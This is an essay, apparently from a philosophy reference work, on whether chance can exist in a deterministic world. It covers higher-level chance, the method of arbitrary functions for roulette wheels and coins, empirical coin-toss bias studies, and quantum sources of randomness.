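| Possibility | Whatever has some chance happens in a world with the same history and laws | Whatever has some chance at a level happens in a world with the same history and the same laws of that level |

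The genetic chance satisfies all three restatements. Mendel's laws and the parents' genes entail a chance of 0.1875, make that the reasonable credence for someone who knows nothing else, and are compatible with the peas turning out differently. We could learn more about the peas from Newton's laws, but not through the genetic chance, so those laws are inadmissible when we use that chance as a guide.

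The restatement about credence has a gap, because "history" still includes the position of every particle. Someone who knew this history might work out Newton's laws from it and predict the peas. Glynn notices this and suggests limiting the history to facts at the same level of description as the chance.

Schaffer can ask why anyone should prefer the weaker principle about possibility. Glynn answers with an almost deterministic world, where the offspring will have round green peas unless an extremely improbable quantum event intervenes. That remote possibility is enough to satisfy Schaffer's principle, so the offspring can have a genetic chance of 0.8125 of *not* having round green peas. Without that possibility, Schaffer's principle requires the same chance to be 0, although the genetics are unchanged. This is a good argument against someone who accepts genetic chances in the first world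 and rejects them in the second. Schaffer can reply that 0.8125 was not a chance in either world.

Schaffer also denies that Mendel's generalisations would be laws on Lewis's theory, because a summary made up of the fundamental laws and the exact initial state already entails every event. Glynn replies that such a summary would give the result of each actual cross, particle by particle, but no general rule for what to expect when a breeder crosses two plants of a given kind. Mendel's laws supply that rule, and breeders can use it to explain results and to say what would probably have happened if they had crossed a different pair.

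Glynn also argues from causation. Causes usually raise the chances of their effects, so a plant should have a higher chance of surviving if somebody waters it than if nobody does. But if the only chances are 0 and 1, and somebody is going to water the plant, then the chance that nobody will is 0. On the standard definition, a chance conditional on something with zero chance is undefined, so the two chances of survival can't be compared. Causes in a deterministic world would therefore never raise the chances of their effects. Glynn admits that this argument depends on a contentious way of stating the link between chance and causation.

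### Histories that branch only from a distance

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, think that assigning laws to levels is not enough, and that we have to describe a system's whole history at the level we are interested in. They define a history as a function that gives the system's state at each time. The laws permit only some histories. A history is deterministic if every initial stretch of it has only one permitted continuation, and indeterministic otherwise.

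A coarse-graining assigns each microstate to exactly one macrostate, and many microstates can share a macrostate. Replacing every microstate in a history with its macrostate gives a macro-history, and the permitted macro-histories are the ones that come from permitted micro-histories. Two micro-histories may differ from the beginning and yet pass through the same macrostates for a long time before their macrostates differ. Until then, they share a single past at the higher level with two possible futures, even though each micro-history has only one possible future at the lower level.

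Bricmont's doubling rule, which imitates coin tosses, shows how this works:

x → 2x mod 1.

In binary notation, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number, which is what "mod 1" means, removes the digit that has crossed the point. Let the macrostate be the first binary digit, which is 0 when x is below one half and 1 otherwise. As the process runs, the macrostates list the binary digits of the starting number in order. Two different starting numbers give:

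| Start | First four numbers | First four macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65, 0.30, 0.60, 0.20 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

After three steps the two macro-histories are identical. Every starting number from 0.625 up to 0.75 produces 1, 0, 1. Those below 0.6875 produce a 0 next and the rest produce a 1. So the macro-history 1, 0, 1 does not determine the next digit, even though the starting number determines every digit. The same is true of longer macro-histories, because after n digits the starting number could be anywhere in an interval of length 1/2ⁿ, and half of that interval gives 0 next while the other half gives 1.

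List and Pivato work through a close relative of this rule and conclude that its macro-histories can have the same chances as a series of fair coin tosses. They accept nearly everything Schaffer requires of chance, including that the entire past is admissible, but they insist that when we discuss macrostates, "the entire past" means the entire macro-history. On their view, someone who objects that the next digit had to be 1 because x was 0.7 makes a category mistake by asking for the probability of a higher-level event given a lower-level fact.

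This shows that a chance strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with determinism at the lower level, but it does not explain why the chance is one half. The doubling rule allows every finite sequence of 0s and 1s, but a coin that lands heads four times in five also allows every finite sequence of heads and tails. List and Pivato agree that many different chances would fit the same set of macro-histories, and they favour equal chances because these treat the two symbols alike. The equal halves of each interval also suggest one half, but only if we count equal lengths as equally probable. The chance therefore depends on a probability distribution over starting points, as in statistical mechanics.

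### What people could know or do

Handfield and Wilson also allow an event to have several chances, but they distinguish these chances by evidence. Each body of evidence that we might treat as admissible has its own chance function. In a given conversation, the admissible evidence is whatever the speakers could find out by the methods they have in mind, whether or not they have done so.

Suppose a poker player holds two hearts and needs another on the last card. Two of the four cards face up on the table are hearts. Nine of the 46 cards the player cannot see are hearts, so the chance is 9/46, or about 20%. Television viewers can see that the opponent also holds two hearts, so for them seven of the 44 unseen cards are hearts and the chance is about 16%. A cheat who has arranged the deck so that the last card is not a heart can truly say that the chance is 0. The player and the viewers are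 also right, because the rules of poker make the order of the deck unavailable in their conversations.

If the Principal Principle applies to all these chances, they have to fit together. Take someone whose credence matches the coarser chance, and who then learns the extra detail. Updating gives them the coarser chance conditional on that detail, but their credence should now also match the finer chance. The two must therefore be equal:

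Ch(A, fine) = Ch(A, coarse | the extra detail).

When the player learns that the opponent holds two hearts, updating turns 9/46 into 7/44. The equation has the same form as Lewis's rule for getting later chances from earlier ones. Handfield and Wilson use it to answer Schaffer's challenge that a believer in deterministic chance will endorse bets they know will lose. They reply that once someone knows the finer chance, it overrides the coarser one. The equation also excludes cases like Hoefer's train, where the chance based on the pattern of arrivals differs from the chance based on the particles.

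Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance*, observes that it sounds contradictory to say that a coin can land heads when tossed but has no chance of doing so, or that it has some chance of landing heads but can't. Eagle therefore proposes that something has a chance greater than zero of doing a thing if and only if it can do it. What a thing can do depends on which facts we hold fixed. In an example from Lewis, a person who has never studied Finnish can speak it given that they have a human larynx, but can't given that they have had no lessons. Similarly, a coin can land tails given its shape and the way people toss it, but perhaps not given the laws and its exact microstate.

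Once we have chosen the facts to hold fixed, it is an objective matter whether landing tails is compatible with them, so neither claim about the coin is subjective. "Can" in this sense also doesn't require skill or control. Eagle imagines a hopeless darts player who throws at random. We may hesitate to say that this player can hit the board, but only because we sometimes use "can" to mean that someone would succeed if they tried. That meaning doesn't apply to a coin, which can land heads without trying to do anything.

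Eagle's principle covers only whether a chance is greater than zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish a fair coin from a loaded one. It does explain why incompatibilism is persuasive when philosophers discuss determinism but seems irrelevant when people gamble. Philosophers who discuss determinism consider the laws and the whole past, and in that context the coin can land only one way. This defence is awkward for compatibilists, since they have to concede the incompatibilist's point whenever somebody raises it. In the 2019 paper on unsettledness, Eagle grants that some people may find it too "ephemeral" to count as compatibilism.

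### Whether higher-level chance is only ignorance

Incompatibilists can accept all of these probabilities but deny that they are chances. Gallow notes in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* that incompatibilists are likely to agree with most everyday claims about chance once they have translated them into claims about epistemic probability. Levels of description make this translation easy, because a "higher-level chance" would be the credence of someone who knows only the coarse facts. For example, someone who has seen only the digits 1, 0, 1 gives a probability of one half to the next digit being 1 because they can't see x.

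List and Pivato reply that this treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. Suppose a gambler is about to throw two dice. The chance of a pair of ones is 1/36, and it remains 1/36 given the complete macro-history so far. Now suppose the gambler has already thrown them behind a screen. Your credence is still 1/36, but learning the complete macro-history, which includes the result, would change it to 1 or 0. They say that only the uncertainty about the hidden throw is purely a matter of ignorance, and that a critic who calls both probabilities epistemic can no longer distinguish the two cases.

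The critic can use Lewis's notion of counterfeit chance to distinguish the hidden throw from the next one. Looking behind the screen would change the probability for the hidden throw, but nothing people can feasibly find out before the next throw would change the probability for that one. So this reply shows that there are two kinds of case, which Lewis had already accepted, but not that one of them involves genuine chance.

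A better reply is that branching does not depend on anyone's ignorance. The doubling rule allows either digit to follow 1, 0, 1, and this mathematical fact would still hold if everybody knew x. List and Pivato accept that people may use coarse descriptions only because their minds are limited, but point out that what is true at a level need not be about those limits. This seems right about which outcomes are possible at each level, but less convincing about their probabilities, because branching alone does not determine them.

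List and Pivato also doubt that incompatibilists can ever be sure they have found a genuine chance. Any indeterministic system could have a lower level that consists of a book and a clock. The book never changes and records the system's entire history, including its future. The clock shows which moment the system has reached. The present state of the book and clock fixes every later one, so this lower level is deterministic, and the original system is a coarse-graining of it. No observation of a decaying atom could rule out such a book. But this is a problem about knowledge. An incompatibilist can say that the atom has a genuine chance of decaying if there is no such book, and that the mere possibility of one is no reason to believe in it.

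Eagle's objection that a chancy outcome cannot already be settled is harder to answer, and does not rely on any claim about ignorance. In a deterministic world the past and the laws seem to settle everything, and a less precise description of the past may hide this without changing it. If x started at 0.7, the fourth digit was settled from the start, even for people who talk only about macrostates. Those who think that laws summarise the world's history can reply that the laws depend partly on the future. If the future is not settled, neither are the laws, and the past cannot settle anything without them. Anyone who thinks that laws govern events needs another answer. They could say that outcomes are settled only relative to a level of description, but this is much less natural than saying that chances are.

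### A bettor who learns the microstate

Suppose a bookmaker runs the doubling process in secret and announces only the digits. After 1, 0, 1, the bookmaker offers an even-money bet of £10 that the next digit is 1. A bettor who has heard only the digits has a credence of one half, so for this bettor the bet has an expected value of £0. Another bettor finds out that the starting number was 0.7. The process has gone 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, so the next number is 0.6, whose first binary digit is 1. This bettor is certain to win £10 and should take the bet.

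If the probability of one half only measures ignorance, this is easy to explain, because the second bettor has better evidence. On Glynn's account the digit has two chances, one half and one, and the restated principle about credence does not determine which of them someone who knows both should use. Glynn thinks it plausible that they should follow the fundamental chance, since their evidence entails the result. That is surely correct, but their evidence, rather than the level of description, justifies the choice.

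The case is more awkward for List and Pivato. The fact that x was 0.7 is not part of the macro-history, so the bettor cannot use it to update the higher-level chance. The bettor can switch to the lower level, where the chance is 1, but the theory has no rule for when to switch. An obvious rule would be to bet at the finest level one knows about. To justify it, we would have to say that knowing x makes the next macrostate more probable, which mixes levels in the way List and Pivato forbid.

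Handfield and Wilson can handle the bet, because conditioning the coarser chance on x = 0.7 gives 1. But their view seems to make chance depend too much on what people can find out. If the bookmaker began selling the exact value of x for £1, anyone at the table could know it. On their view, the chance of the next digit being 1 would then no longer be one half in that conversation, even for a bettor who didn't buy the value. That bettor's credence would still be one half, as it would be for a coin hidden under a cup. The chance would have changed because of what the bookmaker sells, even though the process is the same.

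Because real instruments have limited precision, a chance of one half is harder to dismiss as the viewpoint of people who happen to know very little. A bettor who can read the current value of x to ten binary digits knows the present macrostate and the next nine, and will win nine bets in a row. On the tenth, their chance of winning is one half again. Each additional digit of precision allows one more certain win. List and Pivato find that, in their version of the process, some chances strictly between 0 and 1 remain however finely we divide the interval into a finite number of parts. Bettors with very different instruments will therefore disagree about the next few digits but nearly agree about digits far enough ahead. They agree because doubling magnifies the small differences their instruments cannot detect, and each bettor spreads their credence smoothly over those differences.

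## The view that chances come from physical dynamics and reasonable belief

Roulette wheels and tossed coins magnify small differences in how they start, much as the doubling process does. As a result, people who disagree about how hard a croupier spins a wheel should still agree almost exactly on the probability of black. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries recognized this in 1886, and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré later supplied the mathematics. The argument is called the method of arbitrary functions because almost any distribution of starting speeds gives nearly the same probability. Several philosophers have tried to base an account of deterministic chance on it, and they differ mainly over where the distribution comes from.

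### A roulette wheel

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow considers a simplified wheel with 36 pockets, each 10° wide and alternately black and red. A fixed pointer shows which colour has won, and it begins at the edge of a black pocket. The croupier gives the wheel a speed of V degrees per second, and friction slows it at a constant rate δ. The wheel stops after V/δ seconds. Its average speed until then is V/2, so it turns through

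θ = V/2 × V/δ = V²/2δ

degrees. Black wins if θ is between 0° and 10°, red wins if it is between 10° and 20°, and the pattern repeats every 20°.

Suppose δ is 10°/s² and V is 360°/s. The wheel spins for 36 seconds and turns through 360²/20 = 6,480°, which is exactly 18 turns. The wheel has to turn 10° further to carry the pointer across the black pocket and into the next red one, which requires a starting speed of √(20 × 6,490), or about 360.28°/s. A change of 0.28°/s, less than 0.1%, therefore switches the colour.

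| Starting speed (°/s) | Total turn | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 360.00 to 360.28 | 6,480° to 6,490° | Black |
| 360.28 to 360.56 | 6,490° to 6,500° | Red |
| 360.56 to 360.83 | 6,500° to 6,510° | Black |
| 360.83 to 361.11 | 6,510° to 6,520° | Red |

An initial distribution spreads probability over these speeds, and the probability of black is the total that falls in the black bands. Each black band is almost exactly as wide as the red band after it, so if the distribution hardly changes over half a degree per second, the two bands in each pair have nearly equal probability. Even if the probability density falls fairly steeply, by 1% with each extra degree per second, black gets only about 50.1% of a pair's probability. Where the density rises just as steeply, red has a similar advantage, and these advantages largely cancel out.

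People can therefore disagree completely about the speed and still nearly agree about the probability of each colour. Suppose one gambler thinks every speed from 200 to 300°/s is equally probable, and another thinks the same of every speed from 300 to 400°/s. The first should give black a probability of 50.04% and the second 50.02%.

The same reasoning explains why successive spins are independent. If we plot the speed of one spin against the speed of the next, the bands form a chessboard of tiny rectangles, and each of the four colour combinations covers about a quarter of the plot. Any smooth distribution over the plot gives each combination a probability of about one quarter, even if a croupier who pushes hard once tends to push hard again. The results would be linked only if the speed of one spin fixed the speed of the other to within a fraction of a degree per second.

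Some distributions give a different answer. If a gambler is certain that the speed is between 360.00 and 360.25°/s, black has a probability of 100%. A distribution can also cover a wide range of speeds but peak over every black band. If it is nine times as dense over the black bands as over the red ones, black has a probability of 90%. Gallow calls this "the problem of all too arbitrary functions".

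### Keller's coin

The mathematician Joseph Keller analysed a coin in the same way in 1986. Keller's coin starts flat with tails up, spins exactly end over end, and does not bounce. If it leaves the thumb with upward speed U and turns at A degrees per second, gravity g brings it back to its starting height after 2U/g seconds. By then it has turned through

2UA/g

degrees. It lands heads if this angle is between 90° and 270°, tails if it is between 270° and 450°, and so on.

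Tossed upward at 2.45 metres per second, the coin is in the air for half a second. At 20 turns per second it makes ten complete turns and lands tails, as it started. At 21 turns per second it makes ten and a half, and lands heads. Switching the result takes a change of a few per cent, so the coin is much less sensitive than the wheel.

It is still sensitive enough. Suppose the number of turns varies from toss to toss in a bell curve centred on ten. If about two thirds of the tosses are within a quarter of a turn of ten, the coin lands tails 69% of the time. If about two thirds are within half a turn, the figure is 50.5%. If about two thirds are within one whole turn, the figure differs from 50% by less than one part in a hundred million.

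### Limits and Strevens's conditions

Mathematicians have tried to deal with comb-shaped distributions by taking limits. Poincaré showed that if the distribution of speeds stays the same while the wheel has more and more pockets, the probability of black approaches one half. This works for every distribution that has a density, meaning that its probability is spread continuously, and even the comb qualifies. Eberhard Hopf proved in 1934 that the same thing happens as friction approaches zero and the wheel turns further. Keller let the coin's upward speed and spin grow without limit. In each case the bands eventually become much narrower than the teeth of the comb, so each tooth covers many bands of both kinds.

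Gallow doubts that these results give the chances of real wheels. The equation for the wheel is incorrect at very high speeds, and a wheel spinning at nearly the speed of light would set off a thermonuclear explosion. Real croupiers spin slowly, so a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on enormous speeds is little help in predicting how often their wheels will stop on black. The number of pockets raises a similar difficulty, because a gambler wants to know about a wheel with 36 pockets.

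The philosopher Michael Strevens instead places two conditions on the process as it is. The dynamics must be *microconstant*, meaning that about the same proportion of any small range of starting conditions leads to the outcome, as long as the range is not too small. Near 360°/s, about half of any range a few degrees per second wide leads to black. The distribution of starting conditions must also be *macroperiodic*, meaning approximately uniform over such small ranges. Together these conditions make the probability of the outcome approximately equal to the constant proportion. That proportion would be three quarters, for example, if the black pockets were 15° wide and the red ones 5°.

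The comb is not macroperiodic, so Strevens's conditions exclude it. A slow spin fails for a different reason. At starting speeds below 20°/s, our wheel stops on black if the speed is at most 14.1°/s and on red otherwise. Someone who thinks all speeds in this range are equally probable should be 71% confident of black, while someone who expects speeds near 20°/s should bet on red. Gallow suggests that a process like this may still have a chance, but perhaps one we can only place within a wide interval.

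### Tossing real coins

*The Not So Random Coin Toss* (Texas Public Radio, 2004) reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis made coin tosses repeatable with a machine built by Harvard engineers. A coin that starts heads up in the machine lands heads up, because the launches vary so little that they all fall in the same band.

People vary much more, but they do not toss coins exactly end over end as Keller assumed. Their coins wobble, and Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out that this favours whichever side starts facing up. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of that side. While the coin is in the air, the arrow circles around a fixed direction, the direction of the coin's angular momentum, and keeps a constant angle ψ from it. The starting side faces up whenever the arrow points above the horizontal. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It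 Started On* (2026), the arrow's height is

cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos φ,

where φ measures how far around its circle the arrow has travelled. The second term is positive half the time and negative half the time. The first is positive unless ψ is exactly 90°, so it lifts the whole circle towards the starting side.

If the coin is equally likely to be at any point of the circle when someone catches it, its probability of landing on the side it started on is

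1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ),

for angles between 45° and 135°. This gives 50% at 90°, 51% at 80° and 61% at 60°. When ψ is below 45° the coin never turns over at all, although Science News reported in 2004 that the researchers sometimes had the complete impression that it had.

The wobble limits what the method of arbitrary functions can show about coins. Small differences between tosses spread φ almost evenly around the circle, whatever distribution we start with, but they do not spread ψ in this way. Someone who habitually tilts the coin will get the starting side more often, however vigorously they toss it. The probability that a human toss lands on its starting side therefore depends on how people tilt coins. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated this probability at about 51% after filming 27 tosses with a high-speed camera.

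A difference this small is hard to detect. They thought a proper test would need about 250,000 tosses, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*. Earlier experimenters had used far fewer, and most had not recorded which side started up. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, collected 350,757 flips from 48 people. The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% credible interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. They landed heads 50.0% of the time, so there was no sign of a bias toward heads or tails.

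The rates for individual tossers ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. The lowest rate is consistent with the wobble model, which rules out true rates below 50%, because that person made only 1,600 flips and their interval included 50%. The highest rates are harder to explain by luck. The person at 60.1% made 2,800 flips, with an interval from 58.2% to 61.9%. Without the four tossers above 53%, the overall rate drops to 50.6%, which is still clearly more than half.

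Bartoš and colleagues also found that the bias faded with practice. They estimate that it began at about 51.5% and had almost vanished after 10,000 flips, perhaps because people learned to toss with less wobble. Tiredness or waning attention could also explain the change. More seriously, the tossers knew the hypothesis, and some may have influenced their results. The researchers filmed the sessions, and an audit found nothing suspicious, but the results would be more convincing if the tossers hadn't known the study's purpose.

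A bettor who knows which side starts up can make a little money from this. At 50.8%, betting $1 at even money 1,000 times brings an average profit of

1,000 × (0.508 − 0.492) = $16.

The figure most people have seen is $19, which appears in a preprint by Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in an announcement by the University of Amsterdam, and in news reports such as *Flipped coins found not to be as fair as thought* (2023). But a rate of 50.8% gives $16. The $19 is closer to the $19.60 we get from another estimate in the paper, 50.98%, which allows for differences between people. The published version has $16, but it still gives the value of the same advantage on a $5 million coin toss as $95,000, which matches the old figure, instead of $80,000.

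A coin's slight tendency to land on its starting side doesn't help someone predict the toss if they don't know which side that is. If they think heads and tails are equally probable as starting sides, their credence in heads is 0.5 × 0.508 + 0.5 × 0.492 = 0.5.

### Where the initial distribution comes from

We calculate the probability of an outcome from an initial distribution. If that were a chance distribution, an incompatibilist could accept the mathematics and add that, under determinism, the actual starting speed has a chance of 1. Black would then have a chance of 1 or 0 as well. A compatibilist needs another source for the distribution. Albert and Loewer make it a law of nature, but there are several other proposals.

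The philosopher Jacob Rosenthal defines the chance of black, roughly speaking, as the share of possible starting speeds that lead to black. This makes chance a matter of physics and geometry, but the share depends on how we measure speed. If we invented a strange scale on which each black band counted as nine times as long as the red band beside it, black's share would be 90%. Gallow replies that we can ignore such scales because correct equations of motion use natural quantities such as velocity and mass. Switching between natural quantities usually makes little difference. Equal steps of V and equal steps of V² both give nearly one half, because neither scale changes much from one band to the next.

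Strevens uses the frequencies of starting conditions, either those that actually occur or those that very likely would occur in a long series of trials. This seems promising for coins, since we can measure how people tilt them. It also excludes the comb, as long as croupiers do not favour the black bands. But a new wheel may have had only a few spins. If we appeal to a longer series that never took place, we have to explain what "very likely" means without assuming the kind of chance in question.

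Savage, who did without chances, proposed in an unfinished 1971 article that the distribution is a person's own credences. He argued that it seems objective because people with very different opinions about V will agree about black if those opinions are diffuse enough. He noted that this does not apply to someone who feels quite sure of the second decimal place of V. Gallow also objects that people may be wrong about the dynamics, like a gambler who thinks a loaded die is fair, and that most people have no opinion about the speed of the wheel or the spin of the coin.

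In 2012, the philosopher Wayne Myrvold improved on this by using reasonable credences instead of actual ones. These are the credences about the starting conditions that someone who knew the correct dynamics could reasonably hold. Myrvold thinks we generally cannot get good evidence about the speed, and without it a comb-shaped distribution would be unreasonable. He later developed the view in *Beyond Chance and Credence: A Theory of Hybrid Probabilities*. The probabilities are hybrid because physics supplies the dynamics and standards of reasonable belief supply the distribution over starting conditions.

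Gallow objects that evidence about the result can make a comb reasonable. Suppose a usually reliable friend tells you that black will win. If you know how the wheel works, you should become more confident that its speed lies in one of the black bands. The tip should therefore raise your credence in black, but it does not change the chance of black.

### Gallow's account

Gallow avoids this problem by using the credences that would be reasonable before someone had any evidence at all. Let D be a correct, microconstant equation that takes starting conditions to outcomes, like the equation for the wheel. The chance of an outcome A relative to D is

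Ch(A, relative to D) = f(the starting conditions are ones that lead to A | D is correct),

where f is a reasonable initial credence function. The chance of black is therefore how confident someone should be that the speed lies in a black band if they know how the wheel works and nothing else.

Gallow assumes that, without evidence, it is unreasonable to be much more confident in one narrow range of speeds than in the range right next to it. This excludes the comb but doesn't require equal confidence in all speeds, so someone may still think 360°/s far more plausible than 900°/s. The assumption is therefore weaker than a principle of indifference and avoids the usual objections to one. Strict subjectivists, who ask only that credences be coherent, would still reject it. Gallow mostly treats it as a starting point for any theory of reasonable belief.

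The account also assumes that there is exactly one reasonable initial credence in any proposition, although it may be vague what that credence is. For example, it might be indeterminate whether the chance of heads is 0.50001 or 0.49999, but definite that it isn't 0.6.

Gallow derives a version of the Principal Principle from this definition. Let A be the proposition that black wins and X the proposition that the chance of A, relative to D, is x.

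1. By definition, X is true exactly when D is correct and x is the reasonable initial credence, given D, that the speed lies in a black band.
2. Given D, the speed lies in a black band if and only if black wins. The rules of probability require equal credence in the two, so x is also the reasonable initial credence in A given D.
3. Suppose someone accepts D and accepts that x is the reasonable initial credence in A given D. If they know nothing else, their credence in A should be x. Gallow calls this the enkratic principle.
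4. Therefore C(A | X) = x.
5. Evidence E is admissible relative to D if adding it to what the person accepts in step 3 would leave their credence in A unchanged. So for all admissible evidence, C(A | XE) = x.

The result looks just like Lewis's principle, but it treats information about the past differently. Lewis would normally count the starting speed of a wheel that is already spinning as admissible. Gallow counts it as inadmissible, because anyone who knows the equation and learns the speed should change their credence in black. Schaffer's argument from the Principal Principle therefore does not apply.

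People usually know a chance without knowing the equation behind it. Gallow extends the principle to someone who knows only that some equation gives A a chance of x. The proof covers cases with finitely many candidate equations, and it assumes that if several of them give A a chance of x, the right credence in A is still x.

Step 5 follows from the definition of admissible evidence, so the main philosophical assumption is in step 3. Some philosophers think that supposing something false about what is reasonable does not change what it is reasonable to believe, and Gallow admits that the derivation will not persuade them. The disagreement hardly matters for an ordinary wheel, since few people doubt that one half is reasonable. Gallow's account has the advantage of explaining why chance should guide belief, which Lewis's principle simply states. On this account, a claim about chance already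 includes a claim about what it is reasonable to believe.

### A slot machine with two chances

Rosenthal pointed out that starting conditions have causes of their own. We can trace a process further back and apply the method again, and the two answers may disagree. Gallow illustrates this with a slot machine that runs on a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic rule whose results look random. It starts from a number between 0 and 1, called the seed. At each pull of the lever it multiplies the current number by a, adds b, and keeps only what comes after the decimal point:

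Sₙ₊₁ = (aSₙ + b) mod 1.

Bricmont's doubling rule is the same rule with a = 2 and b = 0. Gallow suggests a = 9,245.8698 and b = 6.282, so each pull magnifies small differences more than nine thousand times. Someone who knew the seed to sixteen decimal places could predict the first three numbers well but could say almost nothing about the fourth.

The machine pays out when the number is between 0.222 and 0.223. If we try 100,000 evenly spaced seeds, about 100 lead to a payout on the 300th pull. The winning seeds lie scattered between 0 and 1, so the probability of a payout on that pull is about 1/1,000 under any smooth distribution over seeds.

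Now suppose the owners picked six possible seeds at random and rolled a die to decide which one to use. Only the third seed leads to a payout on the 300th pull, so the machine will pay out on that pull if and only if the die landed on 3. A smooth distribution over the ways of rolling the die gives this a probability of 1/6. If the payout is £600, the 300th pull is worth £100 to a bettor at a probability of 1/6, but only 60p at 1/1,000.

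Someone who knows the whole story should clearly use 1/6. If there were 6,000 such machines, we would expect about 1,000 of them to pay out, not 6. The reason for using 1/6 is less clear. Rosenthal considers, but does not finally accept, the suggestion that we should trace the process back as far as possible. But an equation that starts from both the roll of the die and the choice of the six possible seeds goes back further than the equation for the die alone, and it gives 1/1,000 again.

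| What the initial distribution covers | Chance of a payout |
|---|---|
| The seed | 1/1,000 |
| The roll of the die, with the six possible seeds fixed | 1/6 |
| The roll of the die and the six possible seeds | 1/1,000 |

Gallow accepts all three chances and uses admissibility to choose between them. The bettor knows that exactly one of the six seeds wins, and that the machine uses that seed if the die lands on 3. This is information about the seed, so it is inadmissible relative to the equation that starts from the seed. It is also information about the six possible seeds, so it is inadmissible relative to the longest equation. It is not information about how the die landed, so only the chance of 1/6 remains, and the bettor should use it under the deterministic version of the Principal Principle. A bettor who knew about the die but not that one of the six seeds wins should use 1/1,000.

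Gallow's account settles which of several known chances to bet by, a question Glynn's left open. A common rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use statistics from the narrowest class to which the case belongs. This rule also gives 1/6 here, but Gallow can explain why it works. The explanation depends heavily on the initial credences, which determine each chance and also which chance to use. If the bettor learns the seed and can do the calculation, none of the three chances applies, and they should believe what their evidence entails.

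### How objective these chances are

Gallow thinks that deterministic chance is partly a fact about the world and partly a fact about reasonable belief. Moving the weight in a loaded die changes the dynamics, which changes the chance, whatever anyone believes. A casino that used such a die could not defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the weight. The chance doesn't depend on anyone's actual ignorance either. If everybody in the casino learned the speed of the wheel, black would still have a chance of one half relative to the wheel's equation, but nobody should base a bet on that chance. The same is true of a coin in Diaconis's machine.

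The chance does depend on what it would be reasonable to believe without evidence, so it is not objective in Emery's sense. How much this matters depends on the process. When the wheel spins at several hundred degrees per second, reasonable people could hardly disagree about the probability of black by a tenth of a percentage point, so the standards of reasonable belief can barely affect the number. They can affect it much more when the spin is lazy. For a coin that starts heads up, they affect the first or second decimal place, where the answer depends on how much wobble we expect. We can therefore treat the chances of a well-spun wheel as objective for practical purposes, though physics alone does not determine them. The comb is consistent with every equation of motion, so excluding it requires either a view about reasonable belief or some fact about how people spin wheels.

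These two ways of excluding the comb can lead to different chances. Suppose a croupier with superhuman control hits the black bands nine times in ten without anyone realising. If the initial distribution comes from actual frequencies, the chance of black is 90%. On Gallow's account it is still one half relative to the wheel's equation, though an equation that started earlier, with the croupier's nerves and muscles, might give 90%. Gallow agrees that a gambler who has studied the croupier's record should bet on black, because that record is inadmissible evidence relative to the wheel's equation. A gambler who knows only how the wheel works has no reason to prefer either colour.

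## Whether quantum indeterminism reaches coins and dice

If the actual world is indeterministic, an incompatibilist can accept that it contains genuine chances. Suppose an atom has a genuine chance of one half of decaying, and such events affect a croupier's hand or a tossed coin. Then black and heads may have genuine chances too, and a gambler who speaks of a 50% chance may be right even if chance is incompatible with determinism. This requires that quantum mechanics be indeterministic and that quantum events make a large enough difference to ordinary gambles.

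### Air molecules and the tossing machine

Lewis thought it reasonable to regard a coin toss as a genuine chance process because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and the air. But he doubted that anyone could design a toss that we could reasonably be sure had exactly a 50% chance of heads, and suggested that readers who shared this doubt think about radioactive decay instead.

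If quantum events changed the result of one toss in a billion, a coin on course for heads would have a 0.999999999 chance of landing heads. Tails would still be possible, which is all that Schaffer's Realization Principle requires of an outcome with some chance, but a gambler who put the chance of heads at 50% would be badly wrong.

Air molecules seem unlikely to add much more quantum uncertainty to the toss. A coin in the air for half a second collides with roughly 10²⁴ of them, but their pushes come from every side and almost cancel, and the coin lands before any small difference has time to grow. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, thinks the coin-tossing machine shows that Lewis is wrong. A coin that starts heads up in the machine lands heads up, so quantum events during the flight must leave the chance of heads very close to 1 rather than at one half.

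This is convincing for a coin already in the air. But the machine also controls the launch, which people cannot do. According to Science News' *Rules for computing classical probabilities might depend on quantum randomness*, a perfect machine would always give the same result, while a person's control over a toss depends on protein molecules in nerve cells, which water molecules constantly jostle. If quantum events give an ordinary toss a chance near one half, they probably do so inside the person tossing the coin.

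### Collisions and nerves

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that every successful practical use of probability depends on quantum uncertainty. They begin with colliding balls. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely a ball can have both a position and a sideways momentum, so there is always some uncertainty, Δb, about how far off-centre it will hit the next ball. A slightly different point of contact sends the ball off at a slightly different angle, and the difference grows as it travels. If the balls have radius r and travel a distance l between collisions, the uncertainty after n collisions is about

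Δb × (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ.

Albrecht and Phillips calculate how many collisions it takes for the quantum uncertainty in a ball's position to grow as large as the ball's radius. By then there is real uncertainty about which ball will be in the next collision.

| System | Uncertainty at the start | Growth per collision | Collisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiard balls | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 70 times | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 5 times | 25 |
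| Water molecules | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 5 times | Fewer than 1 |
| Air molecules | 3 × 10⁻⁹ m | 4,000 times | Fewer than 1 |

The uncertainty for a billiard ball starts at about a thirtieth of the width of a proton. After seven collisions it is still less than half a millimetre, and the eighth increases it to about three centimetres. In air, the uncertainty is larger than a molecule before the first collision. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all randomness in air and water is quantum in origin.

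They then trace a coin toss back to water in the nervous system. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, perhaps because channels in the nerve cells open and close irregularly as water molecules jostle them. Errors of this size in flipping and catching the coin would change its time in the air by about 0.7 milliseconds. The coin in their example turns about 640 times a second, so the number of turns would vary by about half a turn, enough to bring the chance of heads within about one percentage point of one half.

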